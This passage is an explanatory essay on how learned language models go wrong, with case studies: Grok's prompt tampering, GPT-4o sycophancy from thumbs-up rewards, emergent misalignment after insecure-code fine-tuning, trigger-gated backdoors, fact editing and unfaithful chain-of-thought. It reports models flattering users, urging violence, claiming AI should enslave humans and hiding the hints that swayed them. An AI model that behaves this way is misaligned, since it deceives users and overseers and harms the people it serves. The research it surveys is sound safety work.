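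A rule-based chatbot is a useful comparison for each case. It checks a message against hand-written patterns and prints the reply attached to the one that matches.

### Grok in May 2025

Grok replies on X when a user tags it in a post. Before each exchange, the model receives a *system prompt*, which contains the operator's instructions for how to behave. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that the country's government strongly denies. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes Grok doing this when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics.

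xAI blamed the system prompt. According to its statement, reproduced by IT-Online, someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI reversed the change and began publishing Grok's prompts. It also admitted that the change had bypassed its code review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, and promised new checks on employees' access.

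xAI didn't publish the added instruction or name the person who wrote it. The phrase "rogue employee" came from one of Grok's own replies, according to WSVN, so it isn't evidence of who did it. But the posts do support xAI's claim that someone had inserted an instruction. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist quoted by Newsday, pointed out that a chatbot's answers usually vary, whereas Grok's kept making nearly identical points.

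In a rule-based chatbot, the same person could have written one rule that prints a certain paragraph whenever a post mentions South Africa, without affecting answers about baseball. But a rule that precise might have spread the same claim for weeks before anyone noticed. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* argues that the irrelevance of Grok's replies all but guaranteed that the attempt would backfire, and predicts that later attempts will be subtler.

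### Grok in July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025)). On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and, according to CBS News, made antisemitic remarks about a person's surname. xAI removed the line that day (Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)).

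xAI later blamed other instructions, although that line had looked like the cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had attached outdated instructions to Grok's input. xAI held three of them responsible. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions led Grok to join in when threads were hateful.

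None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. An instruction to reflect a post's tone is harmless when the post is about gardening. Its effect depends on the thread and on what the model has learned from its training text, so nobody could have predicted the result from the instruction alone.

xAI identified the three lines by *ablation*, which means removing parts of a system and running it again to see what changes. This gives a counterfactual explanation, as deleting clicks from a viewer's history does. According to xAI, the update had attached 11 instructions. They form 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations, and each would need many runs because the replies vary. xAI didn't publish how many combinations it tried or how often the offensive replies came back.

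| | What outsiders could see | What only xAI asserts |
|---|---|---|
| May | Near-identical replies about South Africa under unrelated posts | Someone changed the prompt without authorisation |
| July | Antisemitic posts, and a line added to the public prompt and then removed | An update attached old instructions, three of them caused the posts, and the language model itself was not at fault |

Before xAI gave its account, Solomon Messing of New York University told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that a change in training would explain the posts better than the one deleted line. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, also doubted that this line could have had such a large effect. But he noted that all reports concerned the public account, while Grok's private version seemed normal. This fits xAI's later claim that the fault was in the code around the model, but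 it would also fit a separately trained version for the public account. He also warned that posts can contain invisible instructions to Grok, so some screenshots may show replies that users had provoked.

Elon Musk partly blamed the model. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model.

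xAI took Grok offline after 16 hours, deleted the old instructions and tested it on simulations of the threads that had triggered the behavior. The episode still affected the next version, Grok 4. According to xAI, quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded by adding more instructions to the prompt.

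In May, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. xAI said the July instructions came through other code. A review of the prompt alone might therefore have missed them. A congressional task force asked xAI which checks it had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

A rule-based chatbot would print praise of Hitler only if someone had written it, or if a rule copied users' words into its replies. But no single rule could make it match the tone of every post. Its developers would have to write separate replies for joking, grieving and angry users on every subject, and it would have no suitable reply on subjects they hadn't thought of.

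### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to improve memory and use fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

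OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but a simple version shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is the main signal plus w times the users' signal:

| Answer | Main signal | Users' signal | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.32 |

Flattering answers score higher when w is greater than 0.5. But as with the weights in Kuaishou's reward model, an engineer can't calculate how much changing w will alter the model's answers to users, because w affects them only through training.

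OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judged that trial partly by the same kind of thumbs-up ratings it had added to the training, so the behaviour those ratings had encouraged would tend to score well. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

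On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose a full rollback over a narrower repair. It probably did so because it was still working out how several changes had interacted, whereas it already knew how the old version behaved. An operator can roll back a model without understanding what went wrong, but this rollback also removed the update's other changes, including any improvements.

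In a rule-based chatbot, an operator could make the tone warmer by adding friendly phrases to particular replies, and later delete the ones people found excessive without rolling back anything else. But that chatbot couldn't learn from ratings which answers people found helpful, or discuss the details of a user's plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default personality can't suit them all. The company planned to let users choose between several.

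### Goblins in 2026

One of those personalities, "Nerdy", had the side effect of making ChatGPT mention goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. "Nerdy" produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On those figures, "Nerdy" responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as ChatGPT's other responses.

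OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage the playful "Nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this signal tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI applied the reward only with the "Nerdy" prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The company then reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which could strengthen the habit.

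In March 2026 OpenAI retired "Nerdy", removed the reward signal and filtered training examples containing the creature words. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without "Nerdy". OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appears twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

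In a rule-based chatbot, goblins would have appeared only in the replies written for the "Nerdy" personality, and a search for the word would have found them all. A filter could delete "goblin" from any chatbot's output, but like a filter for "casino", it would also delete relevant uses, whereas the instruction in Codex allows them.

### Training a model to write insecure code

The goblins were mostly harmless, but an experiment first reported in 2025 had much worse side effects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extends that experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without warning the user. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it, then gives everyone on the computer permission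 to read, change and run the copy.

After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, up from 0%. For example, it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

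The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, also showed the effect, but weaker models hardly did. A version of the Qwen model trained only to predict text showed it too, so the effect does not require training as an assistant.

Several controls help to narrow down the explanation:

- Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly harmful, so training on code isn't enough to cause the effect.
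- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but didn't show the same broad misalignment.
- Models trained on the same insecure code didn't show it either if the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class.

The last control is the most informative because the code is identical and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intention behind an answer. Flawed code looks like an attempt to harm the user when the flaw is hidden, but like help when the code is part of a lesson on security.

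Stopping training early didn't seem a promising remedy. The Qwen model began to grow more prone to misaligned answers than the secure-code control after about 40 training steps, while it was still getting better at the coding task.

An operator could replace a rule-based code generator's template for copying files with an insecure one without changing the generator's advice about marriage. But the generator could produce code for copying files only because someone had written a template for it, and it would need many more templates to handle 6,000 varied requests.

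### Why the training spreads

A model with two adjustable numbers shows how narrow examples can have a broad effect. Let g be a general tendency to give harmful answers and c an extra tendency that applies only to code. For a probability p, the *log-odds* are log(p / (1 − p)), and suppose that

log-odds of insecure code = −4 + g + c

log-odds of a harmful answer elsewhere = −4 + g

If g and c start at 0, both probabilities are 1.8%. Because g and c contribute equally to the first formula, training on insecure code raises them equally, and nothing in the examples pushes g back down.

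| | g | c | Insecure code | Harmful answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| After training on code alone | 2.7 | 2.7 | 80% | 21% |
| The narrow change | 0 | 5.4 | 80% | 1.8% |

The starting value of −4 is invented, and the last column depends on it. A real model has billions of parameters, and none is labelled "general tendency to harm". Still, the last two rows fit the coding examples equally well, so nothing in those examples indicates which one the operator wants. Adding examples of harmless answers to other questions would favour the narrow change, because training on them would lower g.

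A real model may even learn the broad change more readily than the narrow one. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blogger's summary of a conference paper, reports that the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was more robust to disturbances. Safety experts surveyed before the experiments had not predicted the broad effect.

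Researchers at OpenAI looked for something like g inside their models. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), attributes the effect mainly to a "toxic persona", a kind of character that a model can imitate and that narrow training strengthens. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several fields. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so an operator can't rely on a quick look at the data to find the dangerous examples.

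In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar internal patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

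### How general the effect is

Later work has confirmed the effect but found it less uniform than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found worse results on all six of its tests, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, in deception. It then tested open models from four families, using two training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Some models became significantly misaligned in both runs, and others in only one.

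The format of the examples also matters. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to format their replies as Python code, like the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) kept the content of three training sets but changed the format of the prompts, and the effect fell by 52.5% on average. An operator who tests a retrained model only with ordinary chat questions could therefore underestimate the problem.

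Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce answers that count as misaligned. A 2026 paper also titled *Position*, which calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, trained a model on unpopular tastes in art. Of the model's 918 coherent answers to the usual test questions, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. An earlier study found 4% after training on insecure code. Either odd but harmless data can cause misalignment too, or the usual test counts some merely odd answers as misaligned.

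Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) criticise that test for using few questions and for confusing misalignment with a loss of ability. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately across 8 open models and 13 training sets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in quite different ways, so two models that both score 20% may need different repairs.

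### Reversing it

The OpenAI researchers found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour, compared with the 6,000 examples that had made it misaligned. But when Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models alternately on harmful and harmless data in *An Emergent Mirage*, the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length. Further training may still repair a model, but perhaps less quickly or reliably than the first results suggested.

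Confirming that a model has been repaired is also hard. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Tests that didn't include the trigger would not reveal the misalignment.

When the repair works, it spreads in the same way the problem did. A few hundred good answers can correct a model's replies on subjects those answers never mention. In a rule-based chatbot with thousands of bad replies, someone would have to find and rewrite each one.

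## Editing facts and steering activations inside a language model

When an operator fine-tunes a model, the training program determines which parameters change and by how much. Two other methods give the operator more control over where the change happens. Fact editing rewrites parameters in a chosen part of the model to change one fact, such as which city a landmark is in. Activation steering leaves the parameters unchanged and alters the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs. These methods come closest to editing a single rule, so they are a good test of how narrow a change to a learned model can be.

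### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a fact-editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They tested it on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). These models pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

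To find out which parts supply "Seattle" when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing*. They run the model three times:

1. They run it normally and record all the activations.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer reliably recall the city.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one recorded activation, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

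*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which the probability is 92.3% in the normal run and 0.1% with noise. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 46%, that activation would account for about half of the drop.

Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of the middle layers' feed-forward networks at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that these networks recall facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's name.

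### Changing one fact with ROME

ROME treats part of a feed-forward network as a lookup table. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", this part receives a list of numbers, the key k, and multiplies it by a matrix of parameters, W. The result, Wk, carries what the model recalls about the tower. To "move" the tower to Rome, ROME first searches for an output v that would make the model answer "Rome". It then changes the matrix so that k produces v:

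W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W′ is the edited matrix, and v − Wk is the new output minus the old one. The matrix C records which numbers tend to be large in the keys of ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The update is called rank-one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

C is there to protect other facts. Suppose keys have only two numbers, the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 1) and the Louvre's is (1, 0). If the first number is large in many texts, C might have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C⁻¹k is then (1/9, 1), and the edit changes the Louvre's output by

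(1/9) / (1/9 + 1) = 10%

of the change it makes to the Eiffel Tower's output. Without C, the figure would be 50%. The edit therefore relies mainly on whatever distinguishes the tower's key from others, but it can still affect any subject whose key overlaps with it. It also generally changes every parameter in the matrix a little, whereas someone who edits a rule can leave all the other rules exactly as they were.

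Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, whether this held when they reworded the question, and whether the model still gave the true answers for similar subjects.

| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred when reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
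|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

By these measures, ROME changed the intended fact with few side effects. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text describing him as a doctor in several contexts, and its text about another physicist, Robert Millikan, still gave his field as physics. But the model also generated the claim that Curie invented the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit.

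ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so the reverse requires a second edit. ROME edits one fact at a time, though its developers later built MEMIT, a version for many facts.

### Which country is the Eiffel Tower in now?

A rule-based system might store the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy, along with a rule that anything in a city is also in that city's country. If someone changed the tower's city to Rome, the system would place it in Italy without another edit. Similarly, the rule that Davis added to MYCIN corrected three conclusions at once.

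In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a language model changes its other answers when it should. They devised six kinds of question, illustrated below with the Eiffel Tower. The last column shows ROME's accuracy on GPT-2 XL, averaged over three sets of edits when they report an average.

| What the question tests | Example after moving the tower to Rome | Right answer | ROME's accuracy |
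|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which country is it in? | Italy | 27% |
| Facts about the new city | Which river runs through its city? | The Tiber | 38% |
| Facts that lead to the tower | Which city has the building that houses the Jules Verne restaurant? | Rome | 38% |
| Other names | Which city is La Tour Eiffel in? | Rome | At least 87% |
| Existing entries in a list | After someone adds an architect, who else designed it? | The original architects | – |
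| Unrelated facts about the tower | When did it open? | 1889 | 38% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions about facts the model could recall before the edit, so gaps in the model's original knowledge can't explain the low scores. The score in the last row is especially bad for a targeted edit, because it covers facts that the edit should not have changed. ROME did much better in its developers' test of side effects, but that test used questions about similar subjects, not about other facts about the same subject.

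Famous subjects were harder to edit consistently. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on the logical consequences of the edits was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, presumably including the Eiffel Tower. A model may have learned that the tower is in France from many texts that never mention Paris, so editing its city may not change the country the model gives.

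In 200 cases where the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA, edited with ROME, got a consequence of an edit wrong, it declined to answer in 45%, gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%, and gave its old answer in 20.5%. Asked about the tower's country, for example, it might answer "unknown", "France" or something else.

Cohen and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They left the parameters unchanged and began the prompt with a sentence asking the model to imagine that the new fact was true. On average, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on the larger GPT-NeoX. The operator has to include the sentence whenever the fact might matter, but can undo the edit by deleting it, without restoring any parameters.

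Later research has tried to make edits spread to related facts. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) adds step-by-step reasoning to the prompt and notes that accuracy tends to fall as a question requires more steps. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to carry an edit to related facts, but still describes logical consequences as the hardest to get right. In effect, its rules do some of what the rule about cities and countries does in a database.

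Edits can also leave evidence in the parameters. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how the rank-one form of ROME's update can reveal which layer someone edited, and how the edited matrix can reveal what kind of fact they changed. This could help detect tampering, since ROME can insert misinformation as easily as corrections. By 2025, researchers could sometimes detect edits, but they were still working on the consequences of changing a fact.

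### Finding a fact and changing it are different problems

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't show which layer to edit to change a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Many facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Yet editing at layer 6 achieved 99% of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and editing at each of the other layers they tried, except the last, achieved more than 96%.

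Tracing was a poor guide to which facts could be edited successfully at layer 6. Edits there tended to work slightly less well for facts that tracing located at that layer, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Those percentages may understate how useful tracing is, because edits worked so well almost everywhere that little variation was left to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location should help more. In all these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

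They suggest that this happens because each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed, so a strong enough change in one layer can override information from another. If so, an edit can change a model's answer without removing the old fact from wherever the model stores it. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the editor has correctly explained how the model produced its original answer, which matters for attempts to explain outputs by tracing computations. The experiments covered short English statements and models with at most 6 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

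### Adding a direction to the activations

Facts are usually easy to state, but an operator may want to change something less definite, such as how often a model discusses a subject. In activation steering, the operator adds a list of numbers, called a *direction*, to the activations at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the original activation, w is the direction and α is the strength. A larger α gives a stronger effect, a negative α steers in the opposite direction, and 0 turns steering off.

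One way to find a direction, called *difference in means*, is to subtract the average activation in one set of texts from the average in another. Suppose activations have only two numbers, which average (4, 5) in texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and (1, 1) in other texts. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). Adding w with a strength of 5 changes an activation of (1, 1) to (4, 5), the average for the bridge texts. If the bridge texts are also more cheerful, the direction will probably include some cheerfulness too.

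A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate model that learns directions without labelled examples. It reconstructs activations by combining a few *features* from a very large set, each with its own direction. Another language model then labels each feature, for example "Golden Gate Bridge", based on texts in which it is active. An operator can search these labels for a subject, but a label may be wrong or too narrow.

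In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic publicly demonstrated activation steering with Golden Gate Claude. Its researchers had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet, and they held it at a high value instead of adding a fixed amount. The model then brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions and even described itself as the bridge. The behavior looked much like Grok's fixation on South Africa a year later, except that Anthropic caused it openly and on purpose. The demonstration showed that changing a single feature could strongly affect a large model, but the effect was hardly targeted.

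### AxBench: steering against prompts and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with more conventional methods on 500 concepts, using Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most methods were given 144 examples per concept. Each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary requests. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it included the concept, how well it addressed the request and how fluent it was.

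The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any score is 0, the overall score is also 0, as when a model talks about the bridge but ignores the request.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. They scored detection with the AUC, as SteerEval did for labelled and unlabelled films.

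| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
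| Linear probe, a direction trained only for detection | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered the models best, and its advantage was greater on the larger model. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept but among the worst at making the model express it. As with causal tracing, finding something inside a model did not reliably help with changing the output. Directions may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model's processing than for controlling its output.

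Stronger steering also made every method's answers less relevant to the request. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept, so the low scores don't come from a single badly chosen strength.

The sparse autoencoders may have done badly partly because their automatic labels often described particular words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and label the features, which brought the autoencoders' performance close to LoRA's. This improves the case for sparse autoencoders, but relying on labelled examples gives up some of the benefit of finding features without them. LoRA was also well behind prompting in the original comparison.

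### What else steering changes

AxBench tested for side effects only in relevance and fluency. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues published a broader set of tests, SteerScope, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two sizes of Gemma-2. Besides relevance and fluency, they measured knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, adherence to exact instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

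They converted each of these 11 side effects to a share of the measure's full range, then averaged them. For example, a drop of 0.2 in fluency, which is scored from 0 to 2, would count as 0.1. They also reported each measure separately, because an average can hide a large decline in one ability.

The next table shows some results for the 9-billion-parameter model on English requests and 50 concepts. Each figure is a change on a scale from 0 to 2, measured at the strength that gave the method its best overall score.

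| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

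A-PSR learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and varies the strength of that effect from token to token. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a steering direction from a written description of the concept. The fixed prompt reduced relevance so much partly because it required the model to include the concept even where it made no sense.

A-PSR produced more of the concept than the specially written prompt, but with larger side effects. In the main test of all 500 concepts, it raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. On both models, every activation method that produced more of the concept than this prompt also caused more side effects overall.

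That conclusion might depend on weighting all 11 side effects equally, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the prompt on both counts. When they put most of the weight on just a few side effects, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore have good reason to choose another method.

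Side effects also tended to grow when requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, which testing only in English would not have revealed. On the larger model, HyperSteer's gain in the concept rose slightly, from 1.25 to 1.32, but its loss of relevance nearly doubled, from 0.44 to 0.82.

Both comparisons used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the answers. When Wu and colleagues checked its scores against those of five human raters, the correlation was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 among the raters themselves. That is only moderate agreement, so small differences between methods may not mean much. The Gemma-2 models are also much smaller and older than the systems large companies now run.

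### When steering may still be worth using

The best argument for steering is that an operator can easily adjust and remove it. A prompt has no numerical setting for making a model 20% more formal, whereas the steering strength α can take any value, although doubling it doesn't necessarily double the effect. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so setting α to 0 restores the original behaviour without a rollback like the one GPT-4o needed.

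Yang and colleagues found that difference in means and HyperSteer kept a fairly large part of their effect with only a handful of examples, though HyperSteer's second network had already learned from many concepts. Methods that work with few examples aren't necessarily the most effective. With 24 examples per concept on the larger model, difference in means raised the overall score by 0.21, compared with 0.91 for A-PSR and 1.06 for the specially written prompt, which needs no training examples.

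Weak steering sometimes improved other abilities. On the smaller model, adding certain directions raised scores on a test of general knowledge, while reversing them removed the gain or lowered the scores. This suggests that the concepts and those abilities use some of the same parts of the model. Researchers call such overlap superposition when a model packs many features into the same activations. The overlap is also one reason for unwanted side effects.

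These tests mostly measured how well steering adds a subject to a model's answers, but an operator may want to remove one, such as betting tips. Sparse autoencoders may be better suited to removal. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues that used them to stop models from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, in code. No alternative in that study suppressed the patterns better without doing more harm to the model's other abilities.

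## What a language model can say about its own output

Editing a fact or steering activations shows how the change affects a model's output, but doesn't necessarily show why the model gave its original answer. MYCIN could explain its answers by reading back the rules it had run. A language model keeps no such readable record, so people instead ask the model why it gave an answer or read the reasoning text that many models write before answering, and researchers reconstruct part of the computation from the model's activations.

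### Asking the model why

Adding two numbers is simple enough that researchers can compare a model's explanation with its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. When asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

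The researchers found two calculations running in parallel inside the model, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation differs from its calculation because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text. That text couldn't teach it to get a sum right in one step, so the model developed its own method during training. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the calculation. The reply would teach a child addition well and it sounds plausible, but it is an unfaithful account of what the model did.

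*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives further reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own output. A model may offer the explanation that a user seems to want. It may also give different answers and explanations when a user repeats a question, so comparing one explanation with one answer proves little. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate, so the model may compute an answer differently when it is asked to explain it.

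### Reasoning text and planted hints

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before their final answer. The model takes these steps as input when it writes the answer, so they can affect the result, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. But the steps may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

Researchers test for omissions in a model's explanation by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and added hints such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When a model switched from another answer to D, the researchers checked whether it described the hint's influence.

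They tested three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. When a hint giving a professor's opinion changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. All three reasoning models described the hint's influence much more often than the ordinary models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, DeepSeek-R1 did not acknowledge the influence in 41% of the cases where it switched.

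These rates don't show how often a model follows hints. Suppose model A follows 10 hints and mentions 2 of them, while model B follows 500 and mentions 400. Model B mentions a higher share, 80% against 20%, but it fails to mention the hint behind 100 changed answers, compared with 8 for model A.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short account of a long computation has to leave something out, and the steps it includes may still have influenced the answer. The test can also err in the other direction, because a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. The study used three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), so it supports the objection to the test better than it supports any claim about large models.

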